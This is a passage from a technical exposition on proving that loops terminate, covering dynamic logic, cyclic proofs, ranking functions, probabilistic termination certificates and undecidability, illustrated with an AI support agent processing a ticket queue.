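If the loop ends, the queue is empty and every ticket that was ever in it has a log entry. Only the first line of the proof is specific to this agent. PDL can't prove that line, because it treats basic programs as having no internal steps, so somebody has to establish it from the code that writes the log. The proof doesn't mention the model's replies, and it works for all three versions of the agent. Even if version C runs forever, line 4 guarantees that the log is complete after every pass.

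The property people care about is often not an invariant. Let A be "no message has gone to an outside address", and suppose the agent answers each ticket at the address given in it. Line 1 fails for A, because A can be true while a ticket with an outside address waits in the queue. If the agent rejects outside addresses when it opens new tickets, the stronger formula "no message has gone to an outside address, and no ticket in the queue has one" is an invariant and implies A. If [α*]A is true at the start, a suitable invariant always exists, because unfolding shows that [α*]A is itself an invariant. But proposing [α*]A only restates the problem. In first-order dynamic logic, which includes arithmetic, invariants are harder to find and prove.

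### Why finite rules suffice for valid formulas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Segerberg was the first to try to prove his system complete, but early in 1978 he found a flaw in his proof, which he eventually repaired. Parikh published the first accepted proof that year, and Kozen and Parikh gave another in 1981. Leivant (1981), in *Proof theoretic methodology for propositional dynamic logic*, instead related the finite and infinitary systems directly by manipulating proofs.

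Kozen and Parikh's proof relies on small models. Suppose that a formula A has no proof. Fischer and Ladner derive a finite list of formulas from A, and a description assigns true or false to each formula on the list without contradicting the axioms. If A has size k, there are at most 2ᵏ descriptions, as with the merged states in the last section. At least one of them assigns false to A, because A has no proof. The descriptions are the states of a model, and a basic program leads from one state to another unless the axioms rule it out.

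The star is the hard case. If a description s contains ⟨α*⟩B, the model is correct only when some finite number of passes through α leads from s to a state where B is true.

- Let S be the set of all states that any number of passes can reach from s. It is finite, so a single formula χ can express "one of the descriptions in S is true".
- No pass leads out of S, so χ → [α]χ is provable.
- The induction rule gives χ → [α*]χ.
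- If B were false throughout S, then χ would imply ¬B, and s would imply [α*]¬B. This contradicts ⟨α*⟩B.

So an invariant always exists when one is needed, and we can write it as a formula because S is finite. For an infinite S, there might be no such formula.

Small models also give a way to decide whether a formula A is valid. If A is not valid, it is false in some model with at most 2ᵏ states, so it is enough to check every model up to that size. Without this limit, one could still search through all proofs and all finite models in parallel until finding either a proof of A or a model where A is false. Both procedures are far too slow in practice. In 1980 Pratt found a method that takes exponential time in the worst case, and Fischer and Ladner had already proved that no method can avoid this.

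The limit also matters for the infinitary rule, because in a model with N states, every state that α* can reach is reachable in fewer than N passes. The shortest sequence of passes from one state to another never visits a state twice, since cutting out the detour would make it shorter. It therefore visits at most N states and makes at most N − 1 passes.

If the formula B → [α*]A has size k and is not valid, it fails in some model with at most 2ᵏ states. In that model, fewer than 2ᵏ passes through α lead from a state where B is true to one where A is false. So B → [α*]A is valid if B → [αⁿ]A is valid for every n below 2ᵏ, and the remaining premises of the infinitary rule are redundant. This doesn't contradict the failure of compactness, because an infinite set of premises has no size k. Checking these premises is a poor method of proof, since a formula of size 20 would need up to 1,048,576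 of them, while the induction rule needs one.

An actual agent is a single model, and its number of states does not depend on the size of a formula. If it has N states, it can reach every reachable state in fewer than N passes. But no such N exists for an agent whose state includes a message history that grows without limit.

### Storing an infinite proof as a finite graph

The induction rule works only after someone has found an invariant, a step that cyclic proofs can often avoid. *A Non-wellfounded, Labelled Proof System for Propositional Dynamic Logic* (Docherty and Rowe, 2019) begins with a system whose proofs may have infinitely long branches. Each of its rules has at most two premises, whereas the infinite proofs considered so far used a rule with infinitely many.

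Each line of such a proof is a sequent Γ ⇒ Δ, which means that if every formula in Γ is true, at least one formula in Δ is true. Each formula has a label that names a state, so "x : A" means that A is true in state x. The main rule for the star, which comes from the unfolding axiom, reduces proving x : [α*]A to proving x : A and x : [α][α*]A.

Without a further condition, allowing infinite branches can make false formulas provable. Docherty and Rowe give a short "proof" that [a*]p is true in every state, for any p. The star rule unfolds [a*]p but also lets us keep a copy of the original formula. Another rule lets us discard the unfolded formulas, leaving only [a*]p, and we can repeat these steps forever. Every step follows a rule and no branch ends in an unproved claim, but the conclusion is false for most p.

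They exclude such cases with a condition on traces. A trace follows one starred box along a branch, on the right-hand side of the sequents. It progresses when the star rule unfolds that box and the branch continues with [α][α*]A, which corresponds to one more pass. An infinite tree is a proof only if every infinite branch has a trace that progresses infinitely often. In the bogus proof, each round discards the unfolded formula, so no trace continues after it progresses.

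One of their genuine proofs shows that if A holds after any number of executions of a, it also holds after any number of executions followed by any number more. The goal is x : [a*]A ⇒ x : [a*][a*]A, and the proof works backwards from it:

1. Unfold the outer star on the right. This leaves two claims. The first is x : [a*]A, which is the assumption. The second is x : [a][a*][a*]A.
2. For the second claim, unfold the assumption into x : A and x : [a][a*]A.
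3. Let y be any state to which a can lead from x. It is now enough to prove y : [a*][a*]A, and the assumption provides y : [a*]A.
4. Discard x : A. What remains is y : [a*]A ⇒ y : [a*][a*]A, which is the goal with y in place of x.

The proof renames y as x and links this last line back to the goal, instead of repeating these steps for y, then for a state after y, and so on without end. The resulting finite graph represents the whole infinite proof. Each trip round the cycle unfolds the outer star once, so the trace that follows this star progresses infinitely often.

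An argument by infinite descent justifies a proof that refers back to its own goal, even though the proof looks circular. Suppose that the goal is false in some state x. Then [a*]A is true in x, and some number m of executions of a leads from x to a state where [a*]A is false. Choose the smallest such m, which cannot be 0. Let y be the first state after x on that path. The goal is also false in y, and only m − 1 executions remain. Going round the cycle again leaves m − 2. The number of remaining executions can't decrease for ever, so the goal can't be false in any state. For proofs in general, Docherty and Rowe measure many such paths at once, which works because any PDL goal that has a countermodel has a finite one.

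A program can check the condition automatically, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the check may take a very long time in bad cases. Testing each cycle separately is not enough because cycles can overlap, as they do in Docherty and Rowe's proof that [a*]A implies [(a*)*]A. An infinite path in that proof may eventually stay in the upper cycle, eventually stay in the lower one, or keep returning to both. One trace progresses on the paths that stay in the upper cycle, and a different trace progresses on all the others.

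### Which cyclic systems are complete

Docherty and Rowe prove that in their infinite system every valid sequent has a proof without the cut rule. The cut rule lets you prove a lemma B and then prove the goal with B as an extra assumption. This is a problem for a program that searches for proofs, because B can be any formula.

The completeness result for the cyclic system is weaker. Every valid formula has a cyclic proof if cuts are allowed, as shown by deriving each of Segerberg's axioms and rules. The derivation of the induction axiom uses a cycle in place of induction. Completeness without cut is only conjectured, and only for formulas without tests. Even if true, the conjecture would not cover while-loops, because the definition of a while-loop contains two tests.

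Removing the cuts from a cyclic proof often leaves a tree that no longer repeats itself, so no finite graph can represent it. *Cut elimination for the alternation-free modal mu-calculus* (2025) explains this difficulty for cyclic proofs in a related logic.

Another strategy is to start with an infinite proof without cuts and find the repetitions in it. *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) does this for a version of dynamic logic without the law of the excluded middle. Its rules take formulas apart so that every infinite branch of a proof contains a successful repetition, meaning one that meets the progress condition. Ending each infinite branch at its first successful repetition leaves a tree without infinite branches. Since each step has finitely many premises, the tree is finite by König's lemma.

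Leaving out cut can weaken a system that isn't designed to work without it. In *Cyclic Proofs, Hypersequents, and Transitive Closure Logic*, Das and Girlando (2022) found that an earlier cyclic system for predicate logic with a repetition operator cannot prove some simple truths about repeated programs without cut, such as the equation (a∪b)* = a*;(b;a*)*. They proposed a system with more elaborate lines that can simulate a complete, cut-free cyclic system for PDL without tests. They consider cyclic methods suited to automation because these methods replace complicated invariants with a more complicated proof structure.

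Borzechowski and colleagues have since given a sound and complete cyclic system for the whole of PDL, including tests. Its rules have finitely many premises, and its proofs are finite trees with links back. They used it to prove that PDL has Craig interpolation, which means that whenever A → B is valid, there is a formula C, in the vocabulary common to A and B, such that A → C and C → B are valid. Leivant had claimed this result in 1981, but his proof has a gap that nobody has closed, and another claim was withdrawn in 2004. The new proof develops ideas from Borzechowski's 1988 thesis and comes with a formal verification in the proof assistant Lean.

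The "progress" in a cyclic proof is progress towards a supposed counterexample, and it doesn't mean the agent gets closer to stopping. A proof that an agent stops needs a quantity in the agent's own state that falls with every pass. The convergence rule, the counterpart for diamonds of the induction rule, requires such a quantity.

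## Ranking functions: finite certificates that a loop stops

We can prove that every run of a loop stops by finding a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. For version A of the support agent, where handling a ticket only removes it, we can use the number of tickets in the queue. Each pass lowers that number by one, and it can't go below zero. Checking a single pass is enough to cover infinitely many runs, because the number falls by one whichever ticket the agent picks and whatever the model writes.

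### Orders in which nothing falls for ever

An order is well-founded if no infinite sequence in it decreases at every step. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are well-founded. The negative numbers aren't, because the sequence −1, −2, −3, … decreases forever, and neither are the positive fractions, because 1, 1/2, 1/4, … does too. So an agent that halves its remaining work on every pass may never finish, even though it makes progress each time.

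A ranking function gives every state a rank in a well-founded order such that if the guard is true in state s and the body can lead from s to t, then t has a lower rank than s. Infinitely many passes through the loop would produce an infinite sequence of falling ranks, which cannot exist in a well-founded order. So if every pass finishes, a ranking function proves universal termination, written ¬Δ(φ?;α) in Streett's notation.

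The rank needs to fall only in states the loop can reach. Suppose version A deletes tickets by their identification number, and a deletion silently does nothing if the number is missing. A ticket without a number could then stay in the queue forever, and the count would stop falling. To repair the proof, one first uses the induction rule to show that every ticket in the queue always has a number, then checks that the count falls in every state where this invariant holds.

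Wiedijk points out in *A large routine* that Alan Turing used this method in June 1949, in the three-page paper *Checking a large routine*. Turing's program computes factorials by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. An outer counter r goes up towards n, and for each value of r an inner counter s goes from 1 to r, with one addition at each step. The difference n − r stays the same while the inner loop runs, and r − s goes back up whenever the inner loop restarts, so neither decreases with every addition. The pair (n − r, r − s) does decrease with every addition if pairs are compared by n − r first and by r − s only to break ties.

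Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this a general method. He drew programs as flowcharts, attached to each connection a function with values in a well-ordered set (a well-founded order in which any two values are comparable), and required every command to lower the value. This proves termination, which he called a global property of the flowchart, "by local arguments". He credited the idea to Perlis and Gorn. Manna and Waldinger already call the method the conventional way to prove that a program terminates. Floyd wrote that the obvious value is the number of steps left, or an upper bound on it, but that other orders are often more convenient and may sometimes be necessary. They are necessary for version B of the support agent, where one ticket can open many less severe ones.

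### The convergence rule

Harel (1978), in *Logics of Programs*, studied proof systems for dynamic logic with arithmetic. Harel and colleagues present such a system, and its rule for repetition under a diamond is the convergence rule:

from A(n+1) → ⟨α⟩A(n), infer A(n) → ⟨α*⟩A(0)

Here n is a whole number, and A(n) is a formula that mentions n. The premise means that if A(n + 1) is true, some execution of α leads to a state where A(n) is true. So from a state where A(5) is true, five executions of α can lead to a state where A(0) is true.

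The rule has two side conditions. A must be a first-order formula, which describes the values of variables and contains no programs, and n must not occur in α. To see why the second is needed, let A(n) be "the queue holds exactly n tickets", and let α be n := n + 1, which doesn't change the queue. If the queue holds n + 1 tickets and we then add 1 to n, the queue holds exactly n tickets for the new value of n, so the premise is true. The conclusion would be that some number of these assignments empties the queue, which is false unless the queue is already empty.

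The rule also needs variables that behave like whole numbers, which aren't guaranteed in a logic for arbitrary programs. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025), which covers a range of program theories, must explicitly assume such variables to prove its convergence rule.

For version A, let φ be the guard, "the queue is not empty", let α be the body, and let A(n) again be "the queue holds exactly n tickets". The proof takes six lines:

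1. A(n+1) → φ, by arithmetic
2. A(n+1) → ⟨α⟩A(n), from reading the code
3. A(n+1) → ⟨φ?;α⟩A(n), from lines 1 and 2
4. A(n) → ⟨(φ?;α)*⟩A(0), by the convergence rule
5. A(0) → ¬φ, by arithmetic
6. A(n) → ⟨while φ do α⟩A(0), from lines 4 and 5

Line 6 covers queues of every length, but it is a diamond and promises only one successful run. All six lines are also true of version C, where a ticket can open others of the same severity, because handling a ticket there may happen to open nothing. A proof that every run stops needs a box in the premise:

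from A(n+1) → [φ?;α]A(n) and A(0) → ¬φ, infer A(n) → ¬Δ(φ?;α)

If A(n) is true at the start, then A(n − 1) is true after the first pass, whatever its outcome, A(n − 2) is true after the second, and the guard is false after n passes. Unlike version C, version A satisfies the first premise, because handling a ticket leaves one fewer whatever the outcome.

In a deterministic language the distinction disappears, and the diamond rule proves total correctness. In his course slides *Semantics & Verification*, Tarlecki states the rule for while-loops in such a language and describes n as a counter of the loop's iterations. One of his examples finds the integer square root of a number N by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. If r is the current candidate, ⌊√N⌋ − r passes remain. The course's small language can't express a square root, but the formula (r + n)² ≤ N < (r + n + 1)² defines the same n using only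 addition and multiplication. Finding a rank and expressing it in the logic are separate tasks, and both are easy here.

Harel and colleagues add that the value may fall by more than 1 in a single pass, and that any well-founded set can replace the whole numbers if the language can express it suitably. If all truths of arithmetic count as axioms, their system proves every formula of dynamic logic that is true over the whole numbers.

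### When whole numbers run out

Suppose first that version B has only severe tickets (severity 2) and minor ones (severity 1). The number of tickets doesn't work as a ranking function, because one severe ticket may open any finite number of minor ones.

No other whole-number rank works either, because a whole-number rank is an upper limit on the number of passes left, and a queue with one severe ticket has no such limit.

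The pair (a, b) works as a ranking function, where a is the number of severe tickets and b is the number of minor ones. We compare pairs in lexicographic order, as in a dictionary, looking at the second numbers only if the first are equal. Handling a severe ticket lowers a, so the pair falls however much b grows. Handling a minor ticket lowers b and leaves a unchanged, so the pair falls then too.

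The lexicographic order on such pairs is well-founded. In an infinite descending sequence, the first number could never rise, so it would fall only finitely many times and then stay constant. The second number would then have to fall at every step from that point on, which is impossible.

Tarlecki gives a loop of the same shape. While x is above 0, each pass lowers y by 1 if y is above 0; otherwise it lowers x by 1 and sets y to f(x), where f is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. He calls the counting rule useless here unless we know more about f. But the pair (x, y) falls on every pass, whatever f is.

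Ordinals express the same ranks as single values. They continue past the whole numbers with ω, the first ordinal above all of them, then ω + 1, ω + 2, …, then ω·2, ω·2 + 1, and so on. The pair (a, b), for a severe tickets and b minor ones, corresponds to ω·a + b. The ordinals are well-founded even though infinitely many lie below ω, because any step down from ω lands on a particular whole number. A queue with just one severe ticket has rank ω. If the pass that handles this ticket opens k minor ones, the rank drops to k, and exactly k passes remain.

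With more severities, the rank has one term for each: a ticket of severity 3 contributes ω², one of severity 4 contributes ω³, and so on. A run might begin like this:

| After pass | Queue | Tickets | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one of severity 3 | 1 | ω² |
| 1 | 4,000 of severity 2 | 4,000 | ω·4,000 |
| 2 | 3,999 of severity 2, 12 of severity 1 | 4,011 | ω·3,999 + 12 |
| 3 | 3,999 of severity 2, 11 of severity 1 | 4,010 | ω·3,999 + 11 |

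Floyd's version of this order uses lists of n whole numbers for some fixed n. A fixed n is enough for any one starting queue, because the highest severity in the queue can't rise. A single function for all starting queues needs lists of every length, and the ordinals provide one order that covers them all.

Whole numbers are enough again if the ticket system caps new tickets at m per pass. A minor ticket has weight 1, a ticket of severity 2 has weight 1 + m, a ticket of severity 3 has weight 1 + m + m², and so on. The rank is the total weight of the queue. A ticket of severity 2 weighs one more than the m minor tickets that can replace it, and the same holds at every level, so each pass lowers the rank by at least 1. For m = 4,000 and a single ticket of severity 3, the rank is 16,004,001, which is the bound given earlier on the number of passes.

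The proof assumes that a ticket opens only tickets of lower severity. If the ticket system rejects all others, the proof holds whatever the model writes. Stating the rule only in the prompt proves nothing, because the model could keep opening tickets at the same severity, which would turn version B into version C.

### Why every loop that stops has a ranking function

If every run of a loop stops, the loop has a ranking function that uses the states themselves as ranks. Let t be below s if one or more guarded passes can lead from s to t. Every pass then moves to a lower state. The order is well-founded because an infinite descent would give an infinite run, and the loop has none.

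We can define ordinal ranks by assigning 0 to every state where the guard is false, and assigning every other state the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all its possible outcomes. For version B, this gives the ranks above. In general, a state's rank corresponds to the stage at which the state is added in constructing the least fixed point μX.(¬φ ∨ [α]X).

So every loop that always stops has a ranking function. But the construction assumes that all runs stop, so it can't help prove that they do. Take the loop that starts with a positive whole number x, replaces it by x/2 if it is even and by 3x + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. The Collatz conjecture says that this loop stops for every starting x. If the conjecture is true, the number of passes remaining is a ranking function, since it falls by 1 on each pass by definition. But we can't know that this number exists for every x without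 first proving the conjecture. A ranking function is useful only if we can check that it decreases without already knowing that the loop stops, which is why programs that search for ranking functions try simple formulas in the loop's variables.

### Loops that stop with probability one

Version C can run for ever, so it has no ranking function. It may still stop with probability one, as in the branching process described earlier, where each handled ticket independently opens two new ones with probability p and none otherwise. Suppose the queue starts with ten tickets. Each pass lengthens the queue by one ticket with probability p and shortens it by one with probability 1 − p, so the average change is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

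| p | Average change per pass | Chance of stopping | Expected number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.55 | +0.1 | about 13% | infinite |

A ranking supermartingale is the counterpart of a ranking function for the first row. It needs to fall only on average. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) gives a definition that it credits to Lechner and colleagues (2022). In the terms used here, it is a function V that gives each state a number V(s) ≥ 0, together with a fixed ε > 0, such that in every state where the guard is true,

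expected value of V after one pass ≤ V(s) − ε.

If such a V exists, the loop stops with probability one from every starting state s, after at most V(s)/ε passes on average. This is because each pass lowers V by at least ε in expectation, and V starts at V(s) and cannot go below zero.

The expected fall in V must be at least some fixed ε > 0 on every pass. Suppose V is 1 while a loop is running and 0 once it has stopped, so the expected fall on each pass equals the chance of stopping on that pass. In the earlier loop, those chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. They are always positive but shrink towards zero, so no ε works. If the chance is 1/10 on every pass, then ε = 1/10 works and the expected number of passes is at most 10.

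When p = 0.45, the number of tickets V falls by 0.1 per pass on average, so ten tickets take at most 10/0.1 = 100 passes in expectation. To see that this bound is exact, let e be the expected number of passes needed to shorten the queue by one ticket. The first pass either does this or, with probability p, adds a ticket, so that the queue must then shrink by two. Therefore e = 1 + p·2e, which gives e = 1/(1 − 2p) = 10, and ten tickets take 10 × 10 = 100 passes in expectation.

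The bound of 100 doesn't require independence. Even if p changes with the message history or an attacker can influence it, V still falls by at least 0.1 on average as long as p never exceeds 0.45 in any state the loop can reach. This is a strong condition, and an average over test runs can't establish it.

When **p = 0.5**, the equation for e becomes e = 1 + e, which has no finite solution, so the expected number of passes is infinite. This loop has no ranking supermartingale, because one would imply that this number is finite. The loop still stops with probability one, as the following argument shows.

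- Pick a large number K. As long as the queue holds fewer than K tickets, it has a chance of at least 1/2ᴷ of emptying within the next K passes. It can't escape this chance for ever, so with probability one it either empties or reaches K tickets.
- The expected number of tickets stays at 10. If the queue reached K with a probability above 10/K, those runs alone would push the expectation above 10.
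- So the loop stops with probability at least 1 − 10/K. This holds for every K, so the probability is 1.

The wait can be very long. By a standard estimate for random walks, the share of runs still going after N passes is about 8/√N for large N, which is 8% after 10,000 passes and 0.8% after a million.

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, turned this kind of reasoning into general rules. One rule requires two functions, one that never rises on average and another that certifies that every reachable state has some finite path to the end. Further conditions link the two, so that a run almost surely stops if the first function stays bounded along it. For version C with p = 0.5, the number of tickets can serve as both functions. They prove that if a program in their model stops with probability one no matter how an opponent makes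 the nonrandom choices, their rule is enough to prove it, given a complete proof system for arithmetic. They say this answers a question that had been open for forty years. Their model allows only finitely many outcomes per step, so it excludes version B's unlimited choice of new tickets.

They also treat loops that stop only with some probability. A stochastic invariant is a set of states with an upper bound on the chance of ever leaving it, such as "fewer than K tickets" with the bound 10/K. An earlier rule used a single such set to prove a lower bound on the chance of stopping. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana found a counterexample to that rule and replaced the single set with a sequence of sets with ever tighter bounds. The argument above also uses such a sequence, by letting K grow.

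Let p be the probability that a pass lengthens the queue by one ticket rather than shortening it by one. A run that empties a queue of ten tickets has k lengthening passes and k + 10 shortening passes, for some k. Its probability is 0.55ᵏ × 0.45ᵏ⁺¹⁰ when p = 0.55 and 0.45ᵏ × 0.55ᵏ⁺¹⁰ when p = 0.45. The ratio of the first to the second is (0.45/0.55)¹⁰ = (9/11)¹⁰ for every k. The probabilities of all finishing runs add up to 1 when p = 0.45, so they add up to (9/11)¹⁰, or about 13%, when p = 0.55.

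Since every finishing run becomes less likely by the same factor, the runs that finish have the same distribution whether p is 0.45 or 0.55, and they take 100 passes on average. Someone who studies only the logs of completed runs can't tell an agent that always finishes from one that fails to finish 87% of the time. To see the difference, they would also have to count the runs that someone had to kill.

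Limiting the queue's length restores termination with probability one, but the loop can still run far too long to be practical. Suppose the ticket system opens no new tickets while the queue holds 100. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana recount a rule by McIver and Morgan that covers this case. It requires a whole-number distance to the end that has a fixed upper limit and falls on every pass with at least some fixed positive probability. The number of tickets now meets these requirements for any p below 1. But with p = 0.55 and ten tickets at the start, the expected number of passes is about 22 billion.

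When the expected number of remaining passes is finite in every state, that number is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 1, since each pass lowers it by one on average. This can fail when the environment makes choices, because each strategy it might follow may give a finite expected number of passes with no common bound over all strategies. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana point to an example where no ranking supermartingale exists and a proof may need transfinite ordinals, much as version B did without randomness.

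### Certificates that a neural network learns

A suitable V was easy to guess for version C, but one may be impossible to guess for a machine whose state is a long list of measurements and whose controller is a neural network. Researchers in control theory therefore train a second neural network to serve as V.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how this works. A proof rule, such as the inequality for ranking supermartingales, specifies the condition V must satisfy. The procedure then alternates between training and checking. The first step trains the network until it satisfies the inequality at sampled states. Training doesn't prove that the inequality holds at other states, so the second step passes the network to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. Here,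 a solution would be a state that violates the inequality. If the solver proves that no such state exists, V is a valid certificate, regardless of how it was trained.

The solver needs the full equations of the system, including the controller. Abate notes that AI components often appear in such models as black boxes, known only from their inputs and outputs. A small controller with known weights can become part of the equations. When a component can be queried but not inspected, only the first step is possible.

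Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, construct V from the value function that reinforcement learning already computes. A reinforcement learning program uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a way of choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 at every step after the task has ended and nothing before. A state from which the task ends after T steps then has the value γᵀ/(1 − γ), so the value rises as the end gets closer. Subtracting this value from the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ), therefore gives a quantity that falls, and Abate and colleagues prove that it satisfies the supermartingale conditions. Their theorem also covers policies that are never meant to end, such as one that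 must keep returning a robot to its charger.

The proof for this kind of reward assumes that a single number H bounds the expected number of steps to the goal from every relevant state. The certificate then falls by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step in expectation, or about 0.0037 for γ = 0.99 and H = 100. Version C with p = 0.45 violates the assumption, because a queue of n tickets takes 10n passes on average and n has no limit. This certificate can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so it can't keep falling by a fixed amount over runs of unlimited expected length. The plain ticket count can keep falling this way because it has no upper bound.

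Abate and colleagues tested the theory on a grid world, a board on which a simulated agent moves with some randomness. They computed the values by solving the equations that define them, checked that the result met the supermartingale conditions, and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM, an established verification program. The test involved no neural controller, and algorithms could already decide whether a policy reaches its goal with probability one in finite systems like this. The test supports the theorem, but it is still an open question whether the method works on large systems, where a network would have to learn the values from data.

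Other methods check the certificate while the system runs, as in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) and a 2025 paper it cites, *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically*. Such a monitor needs to check only the states the system visits, but it can't certify the others in advance.

Using the ticket count as a certificate for version C requires showing that p is at most 0.45 for every message history that could arise. Nobody can establish this by inspecting a large language model's weights, but the program around the model can enforce it. If the ticket system rejected 55% of all requests for new tickets at random, and otherwise opened at most two, then p could not exceed 0.45 whatever the model requested, and ten tickets would take at most 100 passes on average.

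## Where finite certificates run out

Every loop that always stops has a ranking function, but no algorithm can find one for every such loop, or even decide in every case whether one exists. The difficulty depends on the termination claim. Logicians measure this difficulty by counting how often the claim, when written out, switches between "there is" and "for every".

### One start

Suppose first that a program makes no random choices and always gets the same input, so it has only one run. The claim "it stops" means that it has stopped after n steps for some n, and we can check each n in turn by running the program. The question is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure confirms every "yes" but may run for ever if the answer is "no".

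No algorithm can supply the missing "no" in every case, by an argument that goes back to Turing's work of 1936. Suppose that an algorithm H correctly determines, for every program p and input x, whether p stops on x. Then we can write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". So when D is given its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D doesn't. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

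An environment with finitely many possible responses per pass doesn't make the question harder. If every run from a given start stops, then by König's lemma some n bounds the length of every run, and for each n there are only finitely many sequences of responses to check. The claim therefore still has the form "there is an n such that …". The check may take far too long to carry out, but this ranking of questions ignores how long checks take.

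### Every start, and probability one

A program terminates on all inputs if, for every input, there is an n such that the program stops within n steps. Running the program can no longer confirm this, because there are infinitely many inputs, and it can't refute it either, because a program that is still running may still stop. Many mathematical questions have this form. For example, a loop could read a number x and search upwards from x until it finds two primes that differ by 2. This loop stops on every input if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs, which is the twin prime conjecture.

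*Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) sets out the usual scale. A question is Σ⁰ₙ if we can write it as n alternating quantifiers over whole numbers, starting with "there is", followed by a condition that an algorithm can check. It is Π⁰ₙ if the first quantifier is "for every". Halting on one input is therefore Σ⁰₁, and termination on all inputs is Π⁰₂. Each is complete for its level, meaning that an algorithm can translate any other question at that level into it, as in the twin prime example.

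Almost-sure termination is Π⁰₂ too, even from a single starting state. It means that for every k there is an n such that the loop stops within n steps with probability above 1 − 1/k. If the randomness comes from coin flips, an algorithm can compute this probability by listing the outcomes.

Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, proved that the question is complete for this level. Given an ordinary program Q, one can build a program that picks an input at random, with a positive chance for each input, and runs Q on it. The new program stops with probability one if and only if Q stops on every input, because even one input on which Q runs forever gives the new program a positive chance of running forever. Almost-sure termination on all inputs is no harder, because it only adds another "for every" next to the one already at the front.

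They also showed that deciding whether a program's expected number of steps is finite is Σ⁰₂-complete. The expected number is finite if there is a c such that, for every n, the average number of steps is at most c when each run is counted only up to its nth step. The hardness proof again starts from an ordinary program Q. A new program simulates Q on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and flips a coin after each simulated step to decide whether to stop. Whenever Q finishes an input, the new program idles for 2ˣ steps, where x is the number of flips so far. Only one run in 2ˣ gets that far, so each finished input adds about one step to the average. The average is therefore infinite if Q finishes every input and finite if Q runs forever on one.

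### An environment with infinitely many responses

In Version B of the support agent, one severe ticket can open any finite number of minor ones. The loop always stops, but no single n bounds all its runs, so we can't write the claim as "there is an n such that every run stops within n passes". We have to say that for every infinite sequence of responses, there is an n such that the loop has stopped after n passes. This claim quantifies over infinite sequences, whereas the earlier claims quantified over numbers. Logicians call this level Π¹₁, and it lies above all the Σ⁰ₙ and Π⁰ₙ levels.

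A small loop shows the source of the extra difficulty. Let R(x, y, z) be any condition on three numbers that an algorithm can check. The environment picks x once. Then, for y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it picks a z, and the loop stops as soon as R(x, y, z) is true. The environment can keep the loop going forever exactly when there is an x such that, for every y, some z makes R(x, y, z) false. So every run stops if and only if for every x there is a y such that for every z, R(x, y, z) is true. Termination from one starting state is therefore a Π⁰₃ claim. More elaborate loops encode any number of quantifier alternations, and Chandra showed that the halting problem for such programs is harder than deciding which sentences of arithmetic are true.

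*Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment* (Apt and Plotkin, 1986) studies a small language with an assignment that can give a variable any whole number. Termination in this language is Π¹₁-complete. Blair and Vining describe a procedure with such choices that is certain to stop on exactly those inputs that are notations for constructive ordinals, the ordinals that a program can describe. This fits the role of ordinals as ranks. Suppose a loop holds an element of a computable order, and the environment replaces it with any smaller element on each pass. The loop always stops if the order is well-founded, and the ranks needed for such loops can be arbitrarily large constructive ordinals. No algorithm can list enough ranks for all such loops.

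Mixing coin flips with choices by the environment reverses an earlier comparison, making finite expected running time harder to decide than almost-sure termination. In the language of *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023), where the environment chooses between finitely many options, almost-sure termination stays at Π⁰₂. Finite expected running time against every strategy is Π¹₁-complete, up from Σ⁰₂ without the environment's choices.

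Neither of the levels Σ⁰₂ and Π⁰₂ contains the other, so the middle rows of this table are side by side in difficulty:

| Claim | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Every run from one start stops, finitely many responses per pass | there is an n | Σ⁰₁ |
| Finite expected running time from one start, coin flips only | there is a c, for every n | Σ⁰₂ |
| The program stops on every input | for every x, there is an n | Π⁰₂ |
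| The program stops with probability one | for every k, there is an n | Π⁰₂ |
| Every run stops, infinitely many responses per pass | for every infinite sequence, there is an n | Π¹₁ |

### Why first-order dynamic logic is incomplete

PDL has complete finite proof systems, but Pratt's original logic, in which programs assign values to variables, does not. A formula of that logic is valid if it is true in every structure, meaning for every choice of data and operations on that data.

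The failure follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Let α be a program that works on counters by adding 1, subtracting 1 and testing for 0, which is enough to compute anything a computer can. Let A state that all counters start at 0, together with a few basic facts, for instance that different numbers have different successors. Then A → [α]false is valid exactly when α never stops. A computer can list the theorems of any system with finite rules by applying the rules in all possible ways. If such a system were sound and proved every valid formula of this form, we could decide whether α stops by running it while listing theorems, until either α stopped or A → [α]false turned up.

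Even partial-correctness claims have no complete finite proof system. Harel, Meyer and Pratt (1978) showed in *Computability and Completeness in Logics of Programs* that validity is Π⁰₂-complete for partial correctness and Π¹₁-complete for the full logic.

Termination claims do better. Harel and colleagues show that an algorithm can list all valid formulas A → ⟨α⟩B in which A and B contain no programs and α tests only program-free formulas. In other words, these valid formulas are recursively enumerable. They also have a complete finite proof system, which doesn't need the convergence rule. Compactness explains why this is possible even though termination is usually the harder thing to prove.

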